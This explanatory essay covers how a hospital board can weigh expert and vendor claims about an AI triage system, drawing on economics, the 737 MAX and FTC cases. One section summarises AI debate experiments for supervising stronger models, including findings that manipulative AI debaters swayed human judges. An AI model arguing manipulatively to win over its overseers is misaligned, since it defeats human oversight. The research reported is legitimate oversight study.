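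An expert's interests are not always visible. A specialist may have no contract with the vendor but hope for one, and a critic may sell a rival product or have built a career on warnings. A whole field can also share a bias, for example if its funding depends on exaggerating what its methods can do. Comparing two specialists from that field would not reveal it. A useful question to ask each expert is, "Who has paid you in the last three years, and what would you gain or lose from each decision we might make?"

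An expert's honest disclosure of a financial interest does not solve the problem, and may make the advice worse. In experiments published in 2005, the behavioural researchers Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. People who were told that their adviser profited from high guesses discounted the advice, but not enough to correct for the bias. Advisers inflated their suggestions more when they knew that the other person had been told. With disclosure, the guesses were less accurate and the advisers earned more.

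The researchers suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once the other person has been warned. In 2011, the same three researchers reported similar effects in further experiments.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice even as they trust it less, because rejecting it seems to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. But Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that having to disclose conflicts led many advisers to avoid them when they could.

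Most of these studies were experiments with small payments, and a hospital board that deals with the same specialist for years might react differently. Still, the precautions take little money or effort. The board can hire someone who gains nothing from either decision, have its own secretary report any remaining conflict of interest, and discuss the advice after the specialist has left the room.

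### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust them. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they know something about the subject without understanding how they make the predictions.

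The board can ask each specialist what they predicted about an earlier system before it went live, and what happened. It should then check the answer with the hospital that used the system, because specialists can leave out their failures or make predictions too vague to be wrong. Even an accurate record can be misleading, because some mistakes are never discovered. A specialist may have recommended systems that ran for years without complaint because nobody looked for the urgent messages those systems missed.

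A good record over only a few systems may also be luck. If advisers who know nothing are right half the time, one in eight of them will be right about three systems in a row, or about five out of 40.

In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to show that track records can mislead even when everyone can see them in full and nobody falsifies them. Simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each of them tosses the coin once per round and revises their estimate, some more carefully than others. In one version they use only their own tosses, and in another most of them also give some weight to the opinions of the colleagues whose predictions have been best so far.

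Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, following those with the best records made the scientists less accurate on average and weakened the link between their accuracy and the recognition they received. Some of the early leaders had just been lucky, but others adopted their opinions. Soon everyone held such similar views that later predictions could not be used to tell the better scientists from the worse. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round to consult anyone's record, and improved less when half of them chose whom to consult at random.

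Estimating the bias of a coin is much simpler than judging a hospital system, and Huang's scientists collect their own evidence, which the board cannot do. Huang also discusses a similar model with more encouraging results, in which people slowly learn whom to consult. The simulation still gives the board a reason to be careful with a specialist who became famous through a few early successes. Waiting for a longer record would help less with AI than with coins, because many of the systems the specialist had judged would be out of date.

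### Whether novices should try at all

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. He accepts that the five sources of evidence help to distinguish reliable experts, and that people already use them. But he argues that in a lasting dispute, novices lack the expertise to use them well. For example, scientists rely on one another all the time, so an outsider cannot tell whether their agreement is suspicious without knowing how much reliance is normal in that field. Experts' interests are no easier to judge. Climate sceptics may have industry funding, but they accuse climate scientists of chasing grants.

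Experts who judge questions outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing, are often wrong. Levy argues that novices who try to settle a dispute between experts are doing the same thing with less training. In practice, he says, people choose experts by relying on the sources they already trust. Those who trust good universities and journals will tend to find good experts, while those who trust bad sources will choose bad experts even though they apply the same tests just as conscientiously. Levy would rather build institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise. He compares them to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller personally.

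Levy's main examples are public controversies about climate and COVID-19, and in the climate case well-funded campaigners have worked to confuse outsiders. A hospital purchase is a narrower question, and the board has more control over the evidence. Unlike an ordinary citizen reading about climate change, the board can choose specialists without conflicts of interest and commission a test on the hospital's own messages. Levy's pessimism is more persuasive for broad questions that no hospital test could settle, such as how dangerous future AI systems will be.

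The board can also make its decision without knowing which specialist is right. If it cannot tell which one is more reliable, their opinions roughly cancel out, and its probability stays near 0.60. With an approval threshold of 0.80, it should then refuse the system or look for better evidence. If the stakes were lower and the threshold were 0.50, it could reasonably approve the system without resolving the dispute.

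### What a thousand signatures show

A public dispute about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how these tests work in practice. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

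The number of signatures alone is weak evidence, because it does not show how many people considered signing and decided not to. Anyone could apply to sign through a form on the website. A company as prominent as Anthropic might attract 1,000 critics whether or not it was safe, in which case the likelihood ratio of the count would be close to 1. A signature also does not show which of the charges the signatory had looked into.

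The names are more informative. An early version of the list had about 90, including three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, a Nobel laureate in economics, several philosophers and two novelists. Many of them would come near the top of Anderson's ranking, though for work in other subjects. Others, such as Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, have more relevant expertise.

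Predictably, three of the signatures came from leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and three from people who founded or run PauseAI groups. More surprisingly, the signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). By Barnett's test, agreement between people who usually disagree should count for more. But they may have had different reasons for signing. An accelerationist might mainly object to the lobbying, and a safety researcher to the race. If so, the total number of signatures overstates the support for each charge.

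Both sides had interests. Some signatories run AI companies, and one co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Anthropic had far more money at stake, since its share offering raised more than $81 billion. An approver should read Anthropic's answer to each charge and allow for both sides' interests.

A layperson can check some of the charges. Constantin reports the Center's claim that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its promises to pause unilaterally. Anyone can compare the old and new versions. Judging whether the change made the company's models more dangerous takes expertise. The evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is more direct evidence on that question than any list of names.

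The charge also may not set Anthropic apart from other vendors. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat from such pledges. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalised open-source efforts such as its own. The index and the statement do not necessarily conflict, since a company can do better than its competitors and still not be safe enough. A buyer choosing between vendors needs to know both how they compare and whether each is safe enough.

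The hospital board could not decide from either judgement whether to approve its message-sorting system, even if the system ran on Claude, because none of the charges concerns how often the system marks an urgent message as routine. Whether a company is careful or reckless, its system may work or fail in a particular hospital. The board should therefore barely change its 0.60 in response to the statement or to a vendor's good reputation for AI safety. The charge about weakened pledges would matter more if the board were relying on a promise from Anthropic, such as to keep a particular version of its model available, because the board would then have a reason to get that promise in the contract. The board might also refuse to do business with a company whose conduct it thinks dangerous, but that would be an ethical decision about the company, and the system could still be sound.

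## Handing part of the decision to someone else

Once the hospital board has found a specialist worth listening to, it must choose how much of the decision to hand over. It can ask for advice and then decide, let the specialist decide, or hear two specialists argue for opposite conclusions. Economists have compared these arrangements since the 1980s, and researchers have recently tested debates in which AI systems act as the advisers.

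### Advice from someone with slightly different aims

A competent adviser may still want a different outcome from the approver. The hospital's chief information officer, for example, may know how much of the message traffic the new system could handle well, but favour new technology slightly more than is good for the patients. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact that the approver does not. The adviser sends a message that the approver cannot check, and faces no penalty for misleading. In the model, when the two parties' preferences differ, the message can reveal only a range in which the fact lies, and it becomes less informative as their preferences move apart.

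In the standard example, the best share of messages to give the system is a number between 0 and 1, and the board thinks every value is equally likely. The board's loss is the square of the difference between the share it chooses and the best share. The officer always prefers a share 0.1 higher than the best one. This 0.1 is the officer's bias, and both sides know it.

Exact advice does not work here. If the board believed whatever figure it heard, an officer who knew the best share was 0.40 would report 0.50. If the board subtracted 0.10 from every report, the officer would inflate the figure further.

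However, the officer can credibly say "low" or "high" if "low" means below 0.3. On hearing "low", the board chooses the middle of that range, 0.15, and on hearing "high" it chooses 0.65. When the best share is exactly 0.3, the officer wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The officer therefore prefers 0.15 when the best share is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above 0.3, and has no reason to lie. A cut at 0.5 would fail because the board would then choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an officer who knew that the best share was 0.45 would want 0.55 and falsely say "high".

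The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) derive the general rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the two ranges have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. A third range does not fit, because the second and third would need lengths of more than 0.4 and 0.8. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even a second range does not fit, so nothing the officer says is credible.

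The average loss within a range is its length squared, divided by 12. With "low" and "high", the board's expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no advice. Any two words would work as well, and Dean (2017) gives the names of football teams as an example in a set of notes called *Cheap Talk*. Advice can also fail completely at any bias if the board expects empty talk, because the officer then has no reason to offer anything else.

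### When to let the adviser decide

If the officer decides instead, the share will always be 0.1 too high, and the board's loss will be the square of that bias, 0.01, which is less than a third of the loss with advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that an approver does better to delegate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the approver's uncertainty. The table gives the figures for the standard example, assuming that the adviser's messages are as informative as they can credibly be.

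| Adviser's bias | Credible messages | Board's loss if it takes advice and decides | Board's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | none | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | none | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The board should therefore delegate to an officer with a bias of 0.1 but decide for itself if the officer's bias is 0.3, even though it would then have no information. The board's uncertainty matters as much as the officer's bias. If the board already knew that the best share was between 0.4 and 0.6, its expected loss from deciding alone would be only about 0.003, and it should not delegate to an officer with a bias of 0.1.

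Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the approver worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who expects a veto may propose whatever will get through, so the proposal no longer reflects what the expert knows.

This case for delegation is weaker when the only choice is to approve or refuse. Suppose a specialist will test the message-sorting system for the board. The chance of a strong result is 40%, of a mixed result 20%, and of a weak result 40%. The probability that the system is sound would be 0.95 after a strong result, 0.70 after a mixed one and 0.20 after a weak one. Weighted by the chance of each result, these probabilities average to the board's 0.60. The board's threshold is 0.80, so it wants to approve only after a strong result. A specialist who counts only $1 million of the $4 million loss has a threshold of 0.50 and will also recommend approval after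 a mixed result.

A recommendation to approve then raises the board's probability to 0.87, so the board follows it, and the outcome is the same as if the specialist had decided. Either way, the arrangement is worth $0.2 million on average, compared with $0.3 million if the board could see the result itself. Keeping the final say costs the board nothing here, and it protects the hospital against a specialist who would approve anything, since delegating to such a person would be worth −$1.0 million.

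### What the model leaves out

In practice, an adviser has to find out the answer, which the standard example assumes they already know. What they look for depends on whether they will make the decision or only advise. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with the power to decide learns whatever serves their own aims, while one who must persuade someone else has a reason to gather information useful to both, because the listener will discount anything else. As a result, asking for advice works better than delegating under some conditions.

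Real advisers also face penalties for lying. For example, they could lose their licence over a false statement in a signed report. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models an adviser who can use both ordinary talk and a channel where lying is penalized. A hospital can create such a channel by asking for signed written findings instead of a conversation.

The number of options also affects how far a buyer can trust a seller's advice. Wolitzky describes a seller who always wants to make a sale but does not care which of two products the buyer takes. The seller's praise for either product is worthless, but the buyer can believe the seller about which is better. In his example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both parties better off. A consultant who earns the same from any purchase may therefore give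 good advice about which system to buy but poor advice about whether to buy one at all.

Organisations also have more than one informed person. In *Delegation in Teams*, Arve and Honryo (2025) ask which member of an informed team should decide. Colleagues will tell more to someone who shares their aims, but if that person is biased, the decision will be too. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some degrees of disagreement, this works better than letting the junior official decide.

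The hardest assumption to meet is that the approver knows the size of the adviser's bias. A board cannot tell a bias of 0.1 from one of 0.3, although the best arrangement depends on the difference. The tests for choosing an adviser may reveal the direction of the bias but seldom its size.

### Hearing both sides

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 how a listener who knows little can learn the truth from people with a stake in the decision. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the listener can check whatever they report. If two parties want opposite decisions, any fact that would change the decision helps one of them, and that party will report it.

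Suppose the vendor knows that its message-sorting system misses a third of urgent messages written in Spanish. A critic who has seen the test results will tell the board this, even if the vendor does not volunteer it. The vendor will point out that the hospital's present arrangement misses just as many, which the critic would leave out. The board hears both facts without having known that it should ask about Spanish.

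Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in 1999 why two advocates may also search harder than one neutral investigator. They considered investigators whose reward depends only on the decision. After finding a good argument on one side, a single investigator has little reason to look for one on the other, because an equally good opposing argument would cancel out the first and leave the board where it started. If two people each earn a reward when their own side wins, both have a reason to keep looking.

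Both theories depend on access to evidence. A critic who cannot see the vendor's test data can raise doubts but cannot settle them, so the board should consider the product only if the vendor gives the critic access. Debate also cannot uncover facts that nobody has yet discovered, such as how the system performs on this hospital's messages.

When the facts cannot be checked, the theory needs stranger assumptions. In one version Wolitzky describes, two advisers tell the truth because the approver will do something they both hate if their reports differ. A hospital board could not credibly threaten this, because patients would suffer too.

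### Experiments with debates

AI researchers have tested opposing advisers because they expect that people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two AI models that had the text argued for different answers, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% after questioning a single AI adviser and about 60% with no help. When AI models were the judges, their verdicts became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

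The comparison makes debate look better than it is, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and a board would hope to hire a more reliable one. The judges could also rely on genuine quotations, which made the setting close to the one Milgrom and Roberts describe, where facts can be checked.

Later experiments used harder conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, the single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

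*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an approver's real position by using an adviser that was usually right. Its 192 participants could question a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. They were right on 71%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Reading arguments for both answers first did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. For a board with a reliable specialist, hearing the other side therefore mainly protects against the specialist's mistakes, and it will lead some boards to reject good advice.

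*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half of them started with a mistaken view. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have given 50%, and a single adviser made no significant difference. The largest gains came from combining the judges' separate verdicts. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Directors who have heard two specialists should therefore each write down a verdict before discussing it.

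Replacing the directors with a cheap chatbot would be risky. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same holds for people, a critic who knows no more than the directors will not help them.

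A debate can also favour the more persuasive side over the correct one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. When one side argued in a manipulative style, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. Speaking order made a larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although this may be because people who reason well are more likely to look at such evidence.

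A board can allow for some of this by asking for written cases of equal length and having half the directors read one case first and half the other. It should also ask both sides to point to results on real messages. The judges in these experiments did not have to live with their decisions, and all the questions had known answers. A board would face advisers who had prepared for weeks, on a question that perhaps nobody could yet answer.

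### Three arrangements a hospital could use

A common way to delegate is to give an expert committee a veto, so that no system reaches the board without its consent. Tobar (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Management*, recommends committees drawn from several professions that examine vendors' algorithms, check them for bias and monitor their performance. The paper is an editorial and offers no evidence that such committees catch bad systems. If a committee blocks 70% of unsound systems and 10% of sound ones, its consent raises the board's probability that a system is sound to 0.82, the same as a pass in the earlier assessment example. Like directors who fear blame, committee members may block too many systems, so the board should ask for written reasons for every veto.

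A hospital without such experts can hire a reviewer for a fixed fee, whatever the verdict. This removes the most direct reason to favour approval, though the reviewer may still want to please people who could offer more work. The reviewer also earns the same fee for a careless review as for a careful one. To test for care, the board can include some messages whose urgency its own clinicians have already settled, without telling the reviewer which they are.

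Small organisations can share the cost of a review. Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*, report a discussion among ten leaders from six Minnesota health systems. The leaders said that vendors often gave them too little information to make informed decisions about particular tools, and they were strongly interested in working together. If a thorough review costs $200,000, ten hospitals can split it for $20,000 each, and a vendor that ignores one small hospital may respond to a group of ten. But each hospital would still need to test the system on its own messages, because performance varies from site to site. A mistake in the shared review would also affect all ten hospitals.

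### How delegation turns into rubber-stamping

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail even in an industry with strict safety rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but the law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. This makes sense because those employees know the aircraft better than the agency does, but they also depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers.

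The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. During development, Boeing gave the software more power and extended it to low-speed flight. It could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently.

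After its own investigation, a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work reported undue pressure.

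The FAA had therefore kept its formal authority but lost the information it needed to exercise that authority. Something similar could happen in the hospital without any dishonesty. Suppose the committee approves a system that only sorts messages, and a year later the vendor adds a feature that closes routine ones before a nurse has read them. If nobody tells the committee, its approval now covers a product it has never examined. The board can prevent this by making every approval lapse when the system's function changes.

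Pressure can weaken a committee more gradually. Suppose the chief executive complains about delays, and the committee that used to block 70% of unsound systems now blocks only 10% of them, along with 2% of sound ones. Its consent would then raise the board's probability that a system is sound from 0.60 to only 0.62. The board would see the same signed form as before and might still put the probability at 0.82.

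A long run of approvals does not prove that this has happened, because vendors may fix faults in their products before the vote or submit only good ones. The board can learn more by asking what the committee has made vendors change. It could also send the committee a file with a serious flaw planted in it, such as a test that left out every message in Spanish, and see whether anyone objects.

### What the board has to keep

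Some parts of the decision need no technical skill, and the board has no good reason to hand them over. A specialist can estimate how often the system will miss an urgent message, but people who answer to the patients should decide how much a miss matters compared with an hour of staff time. If the board leaves that judgment to the specialist, it adopts the specialist's threshold without knowing what it is, as in the example of the mixed test result.

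After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress set a similar limit. A December 2020 law bars the FAA from delegating reviews of critical new design features until the agency itself has checked the assumptions about how people will react to them. The hospital's equivalent might be the assumption that a nurse will notice when the system marks chest pain as routine. Directors can understand that assumption and ask nurses whether it is realistic.

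The board also remains responsible for choosing its delegate carefully, as Delaware's protection for directors requires, and for noticing when the delegate stops doing the work. Tobar wants leaders, vendors and technical teams to share accountability for AI-supported decisions, but with so many groups accountable, each may expect another to act. The board should name one person who can switch the system off without waiting for a meeting. It should also be ready to explain to an injured patient why it trusted the people it did.

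## What a vendor's claims and contract terms reveal

The vendor of the message-sorting system probably knows more about it than any specialist the hospital board could hire. But a vendor has as much reason to praise an unsound system as a sound one, so praise alone should leave the board's probability that the system is sound at 0.60. A claim is evidence only to the extent that making it would be costly for a vendor whose product is unsound. The cost could be a refund, a lawsuit or the loss of other customers, and the board can raise it through the contract.

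### Promises that cost more when they are false

The economist Michael Spence described in 1973 how a costly action can provide information that words alone cannot. In a version of his best-known example, employers are willing to pay 2 units to a productive worker and 1 to an unproductive one, but cannot tell them apart when hiring. A year of education costs a productive worker half a unit and an unproductive worker one unit. Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education is worthwhile for a productive worker, who spends 0.75 to earn 1 more, but not for an unproductive worker, who would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can then tell the two apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

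Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that buyers can learn about a product's quality from its warranty before they use the product. A seller who promises to pay for faults will pay more often if the product is bad, so a generous warranty costs less to offer on a good product.

In the hospital case, suppose the vendor charges $300,000 for the year, $200,000 of which is profit. The board asks it to pay $1 million if the system misses more than an agreed share of urgent messages. A sound system would fail this check 5% of the time through bad luck, and an unsound one would fail it 80% of the time. The warranty costs the vendor an average of $50,000 for a sound system and $800,000 for an unsound one. A vendor who knew its system was unsound would expect to lose $600,000 on the deal and should refuse.

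Most vendors will not be certain whether their system is sound. With these numbers, a vendor expects to make money only if it believes the system is at least 80% likely to be sound. That happens to be the board's approval threshold too, but the board should not just adopt the vendor's confidence. The vendor may never have tested the system in a similar hospital, or it may accept a probable loss to win a well-known customer. A refusal is also ambiguous, since a vendor with a good system may fear that the staff will misuse it. The two sides also need a way to count missed messages, for example by having clinicians regrade a random sample every month.

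### How to read silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose five vendors have systems that catch 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% of urgent messages, and each can prove its own figure. If buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, at 75%, the two best vendors will publish their results. The remaining three average 65%, so the vendor at 75% will publish too. The last two average 60%, so the vendor at 65% will also publish, and buyers can infer that the only silent vendor is the worst.

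*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this argument in a laboratory. One player learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a higher guess. As the theory predicts, players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. But many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, and players who expected trusting guessers withheld more.

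A hospital board that buys an AI system every few years gets very little feedback, so it will probably make the same mistake as the guessers and be too trusting of silence. It can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a silent vendor is hiding a bad result. The guessers knew that the other player had seen the number, but a vendor may never have measured what the board wants to know.

The board should ask for evidence that a competent vendor would have. Suppose it puts the probability that the system is sound at 0.60 and asks for results from every hospital that has used it. If 80% of vendors with sound systems would supply these results, compared with 40% of vendors with unsound ones, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or one third, and lowers the probability to 0.33. Suppose the board instead asks for results on messages in Spanish, which perhaps 70% of vendors with sound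 systems and 80% of those with unsound ones cannot supply. Not receiving them lowers the probability only to 0.57. The Spanish test is still worth doing, but the lack of results is weak evidence about the vendor.

### What the accuracy scores left out in one hospital

A vendor that is open about its results can still mislead a buyer who does not know how the vendor obtained them. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they considered five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 interviews and analysed more than 150 articles on AI for diagnosis. The managers were physicians, and most still did diagnostic work, so they knew far more about the task than a typical board does.

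The developers of all five tools reported impressive scores. For most, they used the same measure as the kidney-injury research, in which a perfect score is 1. To calculate such a score, developers compare the tool's answers with a set of answers they treat as correct, called the ground truth.

| Tool | Score the developers reported | Source of the "correct" answers | Outcome at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
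| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a specialist | Explored further |
| Estimating bone age from hand X-rays | 0.99 | Average of three children's radiologists | Explored further |
| Moving urgent chest X-rays up the queue | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Explored further |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | 0.93, well above radiologists | Biopsies | Uncertain |
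| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88, slightly above radiologists | Biopsies, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Uncertain |

The hospital then tried the tools on its own images, and none met expectations. One manager complained that the brain tool outlined half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour. Only the ultrasound tool came from a commercial vendor, and the other four were open-source or came from research groups, so a sales motive cannot explain all of these results. Other hospitals also found that the sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, performed worse than they expected.

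At first the managers asked who had supplied the correct answers. One said she would trust the bone-age tool more if its labels came from specialists who had read thousands of X-rays rather than from students. The question was sensible but did not reveal the problem, because the people who supplied the labels were generally well qualified.

The managers learned more when they asked what those experts had been looking at. For the mammogram tool, the radiologists in the developers' study had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones. The developers wanted a fair contest in which humans and AI had the same information, but in ordinary practice a radiologist who ignored earlier images would be committing malpractice. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for managers, describes a breast-cancer tool that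 made headlines by beating every radiologist in a test of this kind. The article describes the correct answers as a panel's opinions, whereas the 2021 paper lists biopsies for its mammogram tool. With either standard, the test was unfair because the radiologists could not work as they normally would.

The managers' most awkward question was how anyone knew the experts were right. Radiologists disagree with one another about bone age, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, and no further test can show which reading is correct. There were several accepted ways to outline a brain tumour, and they gave different results. When the managers displayed one of their own reference outlines, they argued about whether it was any good.

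The pilots had the same weakness. The hospital judged the tools mostly against the readings of one or two of its own radiologists, so some of the poor results may reflect disagreement between doctors. A manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist were each wrong in many cases. The study therefore gives strong reason to distrust the published scores, but weaker reason to conclude that the tools were bad.

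This helps to explain why the hospital went ahead with three tools that had disappointed it. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be better. They accepted errors from the chest X-ray tool because it only changed the order of the queue and a radiologist would still read every image. One manager did not mind if it marked too many cases as urgent, as long as it did not miss the truly urgent ones. Some of the reasoning was less careful. The managers hoped that the brain tool would save time, although the pilots had not measured speed, and one remarked that the department's chair had already approved the chest tool.

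The hospital board can ask the same questions about messages without understanding the model. Suppose the vendor's nurses labelled each message from its text alone, while the hospital's nurses also check the patient's record. A message about a small bump on the head looks routine until the nurse sees that the patient takes blood thinners. If the vendor's nurses labelled a quarter of the urgent messages as routine because they did not check the record, a system that agrees with every label will get a perfect score and still miss a quarter of urgent messages.

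### Counting what makes the product look good

Even with reliable labels, a vendor can choose which result to advertise. Programming is a clear example because researchers can measure output at each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers who used AI tools that complete lines of code, agents that write code alongside the developer, or agents that work alone. They compared each developer's output after adopting a tool with that of a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

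| What the researchers counted | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of software | 1.3 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise these tools as raising output 17-fold, by 180% or by 30%, and the buyer's customers might still notice none of these gains. The researchers also found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

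Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do. Code has to pass review before it becomes a product, and the tools sped up the writers far more than the reviewers. The study was not a randomised experiment, did not cover software that companies write for their own use, and did not measure quality directly. The multiples may not apply elsewhere, but a similar bottleneck could easily occur in a hospital.

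If the message-sorting system grades 1,000 messages a minute but the same four nurses answer them, the nurses' speed still limits how many answers patients get. The system can still help by putting urgent messages first. The board should ask how long urgent messages waited for an answer before and after other hospitals installed the system, and how many hours of staff time those hospitals saved. The estimated gain of $1 million depends on those results, not on the number of messages sorted. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer advises managers to look at where people spend too much of their time and then see whether AI can help there.

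### What Evolv told schools

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-powered weapons scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The agency alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

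A buyer therefore needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting. The vendor of the message-sorting system could quote the share of urgent messages caught at a sensitive setting and the share of false alarms at a less sensitive one. Both figures would be accurate, but the hospital could never have both at once.

Evolv had also offered schools what looked like independent evidence. Ferguson (2024) writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the company promoted a report by a sports-security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. A favourable report should barely raise a buyer's confidence if the vendor could edit it.

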